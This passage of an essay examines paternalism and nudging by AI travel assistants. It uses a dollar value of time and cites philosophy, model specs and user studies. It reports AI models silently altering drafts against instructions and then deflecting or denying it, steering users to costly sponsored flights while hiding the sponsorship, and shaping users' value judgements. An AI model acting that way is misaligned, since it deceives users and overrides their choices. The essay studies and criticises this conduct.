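The phrase "as judged by themselves" assumes that people have a judgement to consult. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, criticized economists who try to work out what a person would have chosen without psychological errors. They argue that this treats people as if each had a perfectly rational chooser inside, whose consistent preferences are distorted by those errors, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such a chooser.

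Their example is a cafeteria customer who chooses whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front. They imagine a second person with the same tastes and feelings but unlimited powers of reasoning, attention and self-control. This person might also want the cake more when it is at the front, even while knowing that its position had influenced them, and a changing desire isn't an error in logic. Correcting the customer's errors therefore may not reveal one consistent preference between cake and fruit.

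The objection applies to the value of time. Suppose a user picks the connection when the assistant begins with "$120 more" and the direct flight when it begins with "three hours sooner." Both descriptions are accurate, and the user understood both. To book the flight the user truly prefers, the assistant has to decide which choice counts, but nothing in the user's reasoning shows which one does. Similarly, the students in Okada and Hoch's study valued their time more after a good purchase than after a bad one, and neither value was obviously mistaken.

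Sugden argues more broadly in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that if people have no fixed preferences for a planner to satisfy, it is better to give them opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want at the time. For an assistant, this would mean making both flights easy to find and book, without trying to change the user's preferences.

Sunstein replied in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018) by sorting nudges into three groups. Some help people do what they already clearly want, as a GPS does. Others help people with a self-control problem they recognize. In the third group, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge shapes what they later prefer, so the test gives no unique answer. He thinks the first two groups are large. For the third, he suggests asking directly what makes people's lives go better, or looking at what informed people choose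 when they have to decide for themselves.

This reply answers part of the objection. A traveler who mistyped a date has a clear preference the assistant can serve, and the lasting differences among taxi riders in Prague suggest that many people's valuations are stable enough to be useful. But a close choice between flights often belongs in the third group. A user who would be happy with either flight afterwards gives the assistant no basis for choosing between them, and what informed travelers usually choose is another group average.

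The second group is also less clear-cut, because Sugden has questioned whether people who admit to a lack of self-control want others to steer them. A traveler who says every January that they should stop taking miserable connections, and then takes one in March to save $120, has expressed two conflicting preferences. Anyone who treats the March choice as a lapse needs a reason to trust the January statement more.

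### Steering at the scale of AI

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, has a different worry: when AI systems nudge large numbers of people in many areas of life, personalization makes the nudges harder for the public to notice and challenge. People can argue about a warning label that appears on every can, but they have little shared experience to argue from if each of them sees a different message. A general notice that a system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help about as little as a cookie banner. Sunstein says officials who nudge owe citizens transparency, so Koralus argues that personalization conflicts with Sunstein's own conditions.

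Investigators could recover some of this shared evidence by sending an assistant the same request on behalf of many invented users, as He and colleagues did for 193 countries. That would reveal differences between the groups they thought to compare, but less about nudges that depend on a user's private history.

Koralus also expects people and markets to learn less when one system filters everyone's choices. Prices and scientific knowledge come from many people acting on what they know and correcting their errors. A central system applies a model of the world that may be out of date, and its users rarely see the options that the model rules out. People also learn what they care about partly by making decisions, so someone whose assistant never shows them the night train may not discover that they like it.

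Criteria that apply to everyone are also easier for sellers to exploit. Koralus points to companies that already offer to make products appear in ChatGPT's answers. Suppose a popular assistant values every hour at $40, and an airline charges $90 extra for a direct flight that saves three hours. The airline could raise the difference to $119 without losing any of the assistant's bookings. A user who values an hour at $35 would have gained $15 from the flight at the old price and would lose $14 at the new one, but the assistant would still book it.

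Sunstein generally answers critics of nudging by saying that it is inevitable, because every choice is presented in some form and most have a default. An assistant, for example, has to list one flight first. Koralus accepts that people can't consider every choice, but denies that this makes all defaults alike. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout "urban planning" would hide the difference between a street that developed over centuries and one that an official designed. Koralus adds that strong framing effects are hard to find and that some fade with experience, so many choices can be presented in several neutral ways. An assistant could list the two flights by departure time and give the price and duration of each. This order might still have a small effect, but nobody would have chosen it to steer the user toward a particular flight.

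It also matters who owns the assistant. A health agency might want people to see unpleasant warnings, but few people would buy a personal assistant that showed them. Koralus concludes that personalized versions of many familiar nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the system. Koralus would prefer AI that asks good questions and helps people reach their own judgements, as Socrates tried to do. Such an assistant might ask what the user would do with the three hours. That question is useful before a long trip, but such questions would be tiresome before every taxi ride, so assistants still need defaults.

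In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) responds to such worries by arguing that choice engines can serve freedom as well as welfare. Personalization lets them accommodate differences between people, and users can reject their recommendations. He acknowledges that self-interested or badly informed people may control the engines, that the engines may deceive or manipulate, and that illiberal AI already exists. He proposes legal safeguards against these abuses.

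These safeguards deal with engines that fail or cheat. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to Sunstein, argues that the greatest danger of an engine is "that it works." On its reading, Sunstein follows Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek in defending free choice on the ground that people know their own situation best, but AI may come to know it better. If knowledge were the only reason to let people choose, that reason would weaken as assistants' predictions improved, and users should want to hand over more decisions. Quong's reason would still hold, because a person's status as a free and equal adult doesn't depend on how well they predict their own satisfaction. Users who agree with Quong can still delegate, but an assistant would need their permission however accurate it became.

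### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

People argued about this in medicine before travel assistants existed. Doctors once commonly withheld a diagnosis or chose a treatment because they thought it best for the patient. The modern ideal is shared decision-making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient says what matters to them.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that AI could reverse this change. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued system that gave doctors a list of treatments for a patient's cancer, ranked by how well they were likely to extend life. Many patients put longer life first, but some would accept a shorter one for less pain or more time at home. McDougall worried that the choice between these goals was already built into the system and hidden from view.

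In a hypothetical case, one treatment gives a patient 24 months with severe side effects and another gives 18 months with mild ones. A ranking by survival puts the first on top, but because 18 is 75% of 24, the first is better only for someone who thinks a month with severe side effects is worth more than 75% of a month with mild ones. For a patient who values it at 60%, the 24 months are worth 14.4 months with mild side effects, so the second treatment is better. The 75% plays the same role as the $40 an hour in the flight example, and sorting by survival hides it just as sorting by price hides the $40.

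McDougall called for such systems to be "value-flexible", so that they would take account of each patient's goals and prompt doctors to discuss them. A system that collected patients' priorities before ranking options might support shared decisions better than a hurried doctor.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalize medicine, and failed to separate giving evidence-based advice from making decisions. Watson gave advice, which the doctor and patient could weigh against the patient's wishes before deciding for themselves. McDougall answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks and had never said that people should fear the technology.

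The objection about advice is the strongest of the three. If a doctor knows that a list is sorted by survival and has time to discuss that goal with the patient, the ranking overrides nobody. But a busy doctor who reads out the top option passes on the system's values along with its evidence, so advice can become a decision in practice even if the two are distinct in principle.

The objection about personalization is less convincing because it confuses two kinds of personal information. More data could help a system predict how long this patient would live on each treatment, but it would not show how the patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one unless it included evidence about their values.

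Watson's ranking may not have been paternalistic by the stricter definitions, because it applied one goal to everyone and implied nothing about any patient's ability to choose. In that respect, it was more like the assistant that uses an average because it lacks information. It could still lead to paternalistic care if a doctor relied on it instead of asking what the patient wanted. McDougall's complaint that the values were fixed and hidden holds even if the ranking was not paternalistic.

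Di Nucci's defense also covers fewer systems now. An assistant that books and pays for a flight has made the decision, and no professional reviews its ranking before it acts. If it presents both flights and waits for the user to choose, it is giving advice, and the defense applies again, provided the user can see how it ranked them.

### When to override a stated valuation

The case for overriding the value a user has put on their time is strongest when following it would defeat something they care about more. Suppose a user has told their assistant never to pay more than $20 per hour saved. They are on the first of two flights to their sister's wedding, with no internet connection, when the airline cancels the second. The airline offers a free seat that arrives 14 hours later, after the ceremony. Another airline has one seat left, for $400, that would get them there in time. At $20 an hour,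 14 hours are worth $280, so the user's rule excludes the $400 seat. The assistant can book that seat and cancel later for a $30 fee.

Most people would want the assistant to book it. The user set their limit with ordinary trips in mind and has told the assistant what this trip is for. Nobody has judged the user incapable of deciding, so the override isn't paternalistic on Quong's definition. The assistant has corrected a rule that no longer serves the user's goals, and the user still has the final decision because they can cancel.

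The money at stake can't justify the override by itself. If attending the wedding is worth $1,000 to the user, the seat leaves them $600 better off, while an unwanted booking costs them $30. Booking would then benefit the user on average even if there were only a 5% chance that they wanted the seat. The same arithmetic would justify ignoring almost any instruction whenever the assistant could imagine a large enough benefit. Booking the seat is justified because the reason comes from the user's own stated purpose, waiting would lose the seat, and the user can't be reached. The assistant should also tell them when they land and let them cancel without having to argue. If any of this were missing, asking or waiting would usually be better.

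The case for choosing for a user is much weaker when the user can be reached, understands the facts and still insists on the slower flight. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) concludes that the welfare argument for coercion gets stronger when all or most people err. He thinks there is a good case against paternalism when people differ, are well informed and unbiased. Travelers differ in what an hour is worth to them, so rejecting the direct flight is poor evidence of an error.

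Health could be an exception. Suppose a user who had surgery last week wants to save $120 by taking three flights over 20 hours, and their doctor has warned them about blood clots. The possible harm is severe and permanent, the saving is small, and most people who ignored the warning would probably be making a mistake. Even so, the assistant has milder options than booking something else with the user's money. It could repeat the doctor's warning and ask again, or decline to book the flights and leave the user free to book them.

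A user can also authorize an override in advance. Someone who regrets every overnight flight might tell their assistant to refuse to book one before a workday, whatever they say at the time. If they later ask for one, the assistant would be following their own instruction by refusing, and their earlier consent would seem to remove the paternalism. But Sugden's question still applies, because the user may have changed their mind since giving the instruction. A waiting period would be easier to defend than a permanent refusal, because if the user still wants the flight the next morning, the assistant has little basis for following the earlier instruction.

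## What the rules say and what users accept

A user can tell an assistant in advance what it may decide on its own, but most requests don't specify this. People who act for others have long worked with incomplete instructions, and their professions have rules about what they may decide alone. The companies that develop language models now publish rules too, and researchers have begun to study whether models follow them and how much users want an assistant to decide.

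### What a lawyer may decide for a client

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct are a template for the rules that U.S. states impose on lawyers. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the objectives, and the lawyer consults the client about the means. Some decisions always belong to the client, such as whether to settle a lawsuit. The lawyer may take steps that the client has implicitly authorized, so the lawyer doesn't have to ask the client before sending each letter.

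Under the official comment on Rule 1.2, clients normally defer to their lawyer on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to the client on expense. The flight booking looks like a question of means, since both flights reach the user's destination, but it also involves expense. By the comment's standard, an assistant could decide which websites to search, and the user would decide whether three hours are worth $120.

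A lawyer may not take over a client's decision because the client lacks skill. Rule 1.14 covers clients whose capacity to make decisions is diminished, for example by a mental impairment. Even then, the lawyer must keep up a normal relationship as far as reasonably possible, and may take protective action only if the client risks substantial harm and can't adequately look after their own interests. Not knowing the law falls far short of this test. If an assistant stopped consulting a user about expense because they wrote like a beginner, it would be claiming more authority than a lawyer has.

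The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of U.S. agency law, covers anyone who acts for another person, including travel agents. An agent may do what the other person has asked for or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as the agent reasonably understands that person's wishes. If the agent knows what the person means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty.

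Suppose a user asks for "a reasonable flight." On six earlier trips they used the same words and rejected every fare more than $50 above the cheapest. An agent who knew this should book the cheaper connecting flight, even if most travelers would call the direct flight reasonable. On the user's first request, an agent would have only the ordinary meaning of "reasonable" to go on, and either flight might fit it. The law would then excuse a sensible guess, even though it could be wrong for this user.

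### Where the comparison with a lawyer fails

A client usually chooses and pays their lawyer, but someone using a travel company's assistant may do neither, because the company picks the model, writes its instructions and may earn money from the booking. Rule 1.8 lets a third party pay a lawyer only if the client gives informed consent and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement. Developers of language models, by contrast, start by letting the company that deploys a model direct it within limits, and users can direct it within whatever scope remains.

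The number of people affected also differs. A travel agent who takes "reasonable" to mean "cheap" affects a few dozen clients, but an assistant may apply the same reading to ten million bookings. If the direct flight would have left users $60 better off on a quarter of those bookings, they lose $150 million in total. A court that judged each booking separately could still find them all reasonable.

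In one respect, an assistant has less excuse than a lawyer for deciding alone. Calling a client takes up the lawyer's time, which the client often pays for. An assistant can describe both flights with almost no effort, so the main reason not to ask is that asking takes up the user's attention.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized them around five values, the most basic of which is staying faithful to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care over the work and the people it affects. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, which since January 2026 has been a long explanation of the character it wants Claude to have. The table compares the two documents on what most affects a user's time and skill.

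| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives |
| Wellbeing | Point out consequences the user may have overlooked | Give weight to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic |
| Unstated preferences | Use conversations, memories and other context as evidence | Look for the aims and standards behind the request |
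| Assumptions | Don't treat a predicted choice as one the user has made | Don't guess too freely at what the user "really" wants |
| Checking | Seek clarification as needed | Ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and take special care before destructive actions |

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement because, as they take more consequential actions, they meet more situations that their instructions don't address. A request that gives only a date and a destination is one example. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions as appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information rule. The choice between the two flights is sensitive to such assumptions because it depends on the user's hourly rate.

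The new version has a passage on paternalism, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI describes two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases its users did not foresee. One that privately decides what someone wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI wants the model to raise information that might change the person's mind and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but to leave the decision to them.

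Suppose a user has picked the connecting flight, and the assistant predicts that they will regret it during the layover. Under this approach, the assistant is allowed to remind them how they felt about their last layover, but not to buy the direct ticket just because it expects them to change their mind.

The passage is harder to apply when the user hasn't chosen anything. Any booking the assistant makes without asking depends on a prediction of what the user would prefer. If the assistant could never act on such a prediction, it couldn't book the connection either, and delegation would be impossible. The passage makes more sense as a limit on overruling a choice, or on skipping a question the user could easily have answered. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Spec because several considerations favor the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about difficult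 cases. A booking where the user's rate could be above or below $40 is one of those difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution says that a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Similarly, an assistant could warn a user that their connecting flight lands after the last train, without switching them to a direct flight.

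Waiting for a person's answer can hold up a long task, so the constitution also suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. An assistant following this advice might book a refundable ticket right away and tell the user, but ask before buying a nonrefundable one.

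Anthropic accepts a user's reliance on an assistant's skill if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so this reliance is acceptable unless they have said they want to improve. The same would apply to a traveler who is happy never to compare fares again.

### What the companies leave to the model

Neither company tells its models what an hour of a user's time is worth or how to calculate it, and neither sets an amount above which a model must ask before spending a user's money. A fixed rate would suit few users, and OpenAI has a further reason to avoid broad value judgements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone.

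A model still applies a rate when the rules don't specify one. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, two OpenAI models put very different prices on an extra review point, and a user could not have predicted either price from reading the whole Model Spec.

Companies that want to write more precise rules have little independent guidance to consult, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), which also lists eight open problems.

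Much of what the companies specify can also change with the deployment. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can alter, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). In the order of authority described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. So if a travel company builds its assistant on OpenAI's model, a user's preference about time counts for less than the company's conflicting instruction, provided OpenAI allows that instruction.

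### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tested how well assistants from several developers support users' control over their own lives. The test has six parts:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
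- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Language models wrote the simulated users' requests and scored the replies. Overall support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, and more capable models were not consistently more supportive. These models are now old, but the uneven results are a reason to assess each part of that support separately. For example, an assistant might ask the right question about the $120 and then push the user towards one answer.

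A more recent test measured how often models quietly change what a user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks each, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Models could suggest changes but were supposed to keep them separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging it.

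| Model | Tasks with a silent override |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in sensitive fields. The rate on human resources tasks was 66.7% for the two Claude models and 5.1% for the others, and on legal tasks 70.8% and 19.9%. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, it admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the altered drafts are direct evidence of the overrides.

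These results conflict with the aims in Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should be open about declining any part of a task and should not pass off a weakened result as its best work. Some of the changes may have been meant to protect employees or patients, in which case they would not be paternalistic towards the user under Dworkin's or Quong's definition, but the user would still have been misled about what the document contained. Similarly, a travel assistant would mislead a user if it agreed to book the cheapest flight and then booked a slightly more expensive one with a better layover without telling them.

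Users don't always object when a model takes over their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that might distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They found severe potential for distorted value judgements in roughly one conversation in 2,100. In some of these, Claude told users what to prioritize in their relationships.

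Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted value judgement or acted on one. People may therefore like a confident verdict at first but regret following it. A developer that trained its assistant on immediate ratings could reward verdicts that users later regret following.

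The study's rates do not cover ordinary bookings. If an assistant assumes an hour of a user's time is worth $60, that changes what the user pays but not necessarily what they believe, so the study's method would probably not detect it.

### When the company behind the assistant has a stake

A company that deploys an assistant can put its own values into it through instructions. In the experiment on sponsored flights, the researchers instructed 23 models to guide users towards sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others cost $500 to $699, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

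Gary Leff, who writes the blog, points out that the models were doing what their instructions suggested. The experiment is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers ordinary users towards sponsors. Leff also objects to the assumption that the cheapest flight is best, because a more expensive option is sometimes better on one-stop trips from New York to Mumbai, which the experiment used.

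Both points are fair, but a model's obedience to the company is a problem for a user who can't see the company's instructions. The price difference was at least $501, so if a sponsored flight had saved three hours, choosing it for that reason would have valued each hour at $167 or more. A model that would otherwise have valued the same user's hour at $20 could make that choice without learning anything new about the user.

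The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed to have higher incomes and 48.6% of the time to others. Leff suggests that richer travelers may be more willing to pay for a better airline. But the same pattern would also benefit a company that wanted to charge them more, and a user who saw only the recommendation could not tell which explanation was right. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsored flights less often than most models, but it concealed the sponsorship every time. A human agent would normally have to disclose such an interest without being asked.

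Anthropic's constitution lets companies restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against users' basic interests. It doesn't give a dollar threshold, but charging someone $500 extra for much the same trip plausibly breaks this rule, while charging $20 extra might not.

Even without sponsors, a company can gain if its assistant overestimates what an hour is worth to users. View from the Wing quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' trust, but that taking the same cut from every hotel is probably okay. If that cut is a percentage, the company still earns more from expensive options. At 5%, it would earn $6 more from the direct flight in the example than from the connection.

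### What users want to delegate

Travel is one of the tasks people are most willing to hand over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated one everyday task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of it) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average rating | Wanted the AI to do all of it | Wanted it to do none |
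|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Across all areas, respondents trusted a team of a person and an AI about as much as a human worker (3.43 and 3.41 on a five-point scale) and trusted an AI alone less (3.02). Respondents wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more or expected it to save them money, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling.

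Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people favor "bounded autonomy," in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One respondent wanted an assistant to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or decide. The question asked how people wanted the AI to do the task, so many who expected to approve a purchase may not have thought to mention it. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the rest would accept a purchase without being asked.

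The respondents would pay a median of $5 to have AI handle a travel task once. At the official U.S. rate for personal air travel, $36.10 an hour, that is worth about eight minutes. People may have expected to save little time, doubted the quality of the result or assumed that such services should be free, so it would be hard to infer how much someone values their time from what they would pay for an assistant.

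The sample leaned towards people who know and like AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. The general public might want to delegate less.

An earlier field study, Mihale-Wilson's *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (2025), found more resistance to assistants that act alone. It examined 305 people's responses to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which in writing on technology often means steering that leaves people free to refuse. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. The two studies are compatible, since nearly four in five of Wheeler and colleagues' travel answers also stopped short of full automation. Mihale-Wilson's result suggests that a developer who asked users only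 whether they felt in control would miss some of their objections.

### Whether acceptance makes a default legitimate

People can keep a booking they would not have chosen. A user who values an hour at $60 and is booked on the connection is $60 worse off than on the direct flight. Switching would require a $50 fee and half an hour of their time, worth $30, so it makes sense to keep the connection rather than lose another $80. The assistant's developer would count that booking as a success, and if most users kept their flights, might wrongly conclude that they approve of the default valuation.

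Users can also accept only what they know about. Wheeler and colleagues open with an imagined user, Maya, whose agent moves her to a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. She approves the change with a tap. If the screen showed the new fare and arrival time, her tap is good evidence that she accepts the tradeoff. If it showed only the saving, she has agreed to pay less and may not know that she will arrive three hours later.

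People who want AI to do all of a travel task have given broader consent. They have agreed to let an assistant choose, and it needs some hourly rate for their time to do so. That consent covers an honest estimate of their rate, but hardly a rate that the company chose to increase its commission. They also can't consent for the one in ten who want AI to do none of it. A default that suits the first group is easier to defend if the second group can turn it off before it spends their money.

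A stricter test is whether users would still accept the default if they knew the rate and the reason for it. Thaler and Sunstein similarly argued that governments should not adopt a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. A travel company could probably defend using a national average when it knows nothing about a user. It would have trouble defending a rate of $60 an hour chosen because direct flights pay a higher commission, even if no user had ever complained.

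Applying this test to every small choice would defeat the purpose of delegation. Few people want to know why an assistant picked one of two taxis that differ by $1.20, and a user who could look up the rate and change it has little reason to complain. The case for requiring informed agreement is stronger when a choice costs $120, when it repeats across hundreds of bookings, or when the company that set the rate profits from it.

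Developers learn more from users who complain than from users who stay silent. If many users who can see the rate keep changing it in the same direction, the default is probably wrong for them, regardless of their survey answers. If almost nobody changes it, the developer still has to find out whether users agree with the rate or never noticed it.

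## How an assistant can show and learn a user's valuation

Users can correct the hourly rate an assistant assigns to their time only if they can see it. The assistant can show the rate in a sentence that takes a few seconds to read. Other methods take more effort from users, but the assistant learns more about what an hour is worth to them.

### Showing the assumption

The easiest method for the user is for the assistant to state its assumption beside the result. After booking the connecting flight, the assistant could write, "I assumed you wouldn't pay $120 more to arrive three hours sooner. You can switch for free until 6 p.m. tomorrow." A user who values an hour at $20 can ignore this, and one who values it at $60 knows to switch. Neither could tell what the assistant had assumed from a label such as "best value."

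People often like to get an answer before any questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 participants judged 230 items, each containing a user's message, a direct answer and two kinds of question. They most often preferred the direct answer, but they were reading other people's messages, so a bad answer had no consequences for them.

The assistant can also give the breakeven value of the user's time: "The direct flight is worth the extra fare if you value an hour of your time at more than $40." This saves the user from dividing the extra fare by the hours saved, but someone who has never thought about an hourly rate may find those two numbers easier to judge.

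When there are many flights, the assistant can shorten the list without knowing the user's rate by dropping any flight that is worse than another on every count. Suppose the connecting flight costs $200, the direct flight costs $320, and three more flights are available.

| Flight | Fare | Journey time | Beaten on both counts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting | $200 | 9 hours | None |
| Direct | $320 | 6 hours | None |
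| Short layover | $290 | 8 hours | None |
| Long layover | $230 | 10 hours | Connecting |
| Via the coast | $350 | 7 hours | Direct |

The short layover stays on the list, although no hourly rate makes it the best choice. It beats the connecting flight only for someone who values an hour at more than $90, and the direct flight only for someone who values it at less than $15. The assistant should still show it, because the user may have a reason that an hourly rate leaves out, such as a friend who can collect them at that time. The assistant can safely drop fewer flights as it compares more features. For example, the long layover might also belong on the list if it lands at a closer airport.

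### Asking for a rate or a limit

An assistant can ask, "Would you pay $120 to arrive three hours sooner?" The user only has to say yes or no, but the answer shows only whether they value an hour at more or less than $40. Asking directly for an amount, as in "What is the most you would pay to arrive three hours sooner?", takes the user more effort to answer but is more useful for later trips.

The assistant can ask for a rate, such as $60 for each hour saved, or a spending limit, such as $100 extra per trip. Having both prevents two mistakes. With only the limit, the assistant could spend $100 to save ten minutes, which is $600 an hour. With only the rate, it could spend $840, which may be more than the user has, to save 14 hours.

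Researchers have tried several ways to make such questions easier. A prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tells a model to ask one short question at a time, offer a few levels to choose from, and record what the user said as evidence for each preference. The movie questions in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) move from broad topics, such as genre, to details, such as special effects. For the flight, the assistant could first ask whether the arrival time matters on this trip. If it doesn't, the assistant doesn't need to ask about money.

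Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as planning a trip to New York or choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about.

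The assistant's answers reflected these people's stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Either way, a user might say they must land by 6 p.m., agree to pay $120 for a faster trip, and then overlook that the direct flight lands at 7 p.m. The assistant can reduce this risk by repeating the requirement beside the result: "Lands at 7 p.m. You asked to arrive by 6 p.m." Better still, it can check the flight against the requirement before offering it.

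### Learning from a choice

An assistant can learn about a user's rate from what they buy, without asking. Suppose it thinks its user is equally likely to value an hour at $20 or $60. The user then pays $45 extra for a taxi that arrives an hour before the bus. This suggests $60, but people don't always choose what suits them best, so the assistant needs a rule that allows for inconsistent choices. A common one is the logistic rule. For a user who values an hour at *v* dollars, it gives:

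P(pay $45) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* − 45)/10))

The 10 is a scale in dollars that sets how inconsistent the choices are. At this scale, someone who values the hour at $55 would pay the $45 about 73% of the time. A user at $60 would pay with a probability of 0.818, and a user at $20 with a probability of 0.076. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

P($60 | paid) = (0.5 × 0.818) / (0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.076) ≈ 0.915

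The probability that the user values an hour at $60 has therefore risen from 50% to about 92%. If they had taken the bus, it would have fallen to about 16%.

The assistant should now favor the direct flight, but it may still be worth asking first. If it books the direct flight, there is an 8.5% chance that the user values an hour at $20 and loses $60, so the expected loss is about $5. A one-minute question costs this user about 94 cents on average. After a second choice like the first, the probability that the user values an hour at $60 would be above 99% and the expected loss would be about 51 cents, so the assistant could book without asking.

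This example allows only two rates, so the assistant could never learn that the user values an hour at $35. In practice, an assistant should consider many possible rates. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that gives some probability to every candidate model of a person's preferences, so one unusual choice can't rule out the true model.

### What breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that the user paid the $45 only to save an hour. If they would also have paid $25 to avoid carrying heavy luggage onto the bus, the hour only had to be worth $20 to them. Or they might have had a bad day and been willing to pay $30 more than usual to get home an hour sooner. If their employer paid and they would have taken the taxi at any price, the choice reveals nothing about their own rate.

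| What was behind the choice | Chance of paying at $20 an hour | Chance of paying at $60 an hour | Probability of $60 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hour saved | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| The hour and heavy luggage | 50% | 98% | 66% |
| The hour on a bad day | 62% | 99% | 61% |
| A 30% chance that an employer paid | 35% | 87% | 71% |
| An employer certainly paid | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Observing more choices doesn't correct a mistaken estimate of how a user values their time if the same unknown factor influenced all of those choices. An assistant that sees a user take ten taxi rides, but doesn't know that the user's company paid for them, will become almost certain of an hourly value that it has no evidence for.

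Flights also differ in more than price and duration. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task in which the assistant has to infer how much a user cares about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A single choice can be misleading. In an example from *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), a simulated user turned down a $100 nonstop morning flight and picked a $730 nonstop evening flight that took about two hours longer. No positive value of time explains paying $630 more for a longer flight. A strong preference for late departures does, but so do several combinations of preferences, and the assistant can't tell from this choice alone which explanation is right.

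### Starting before the first choice

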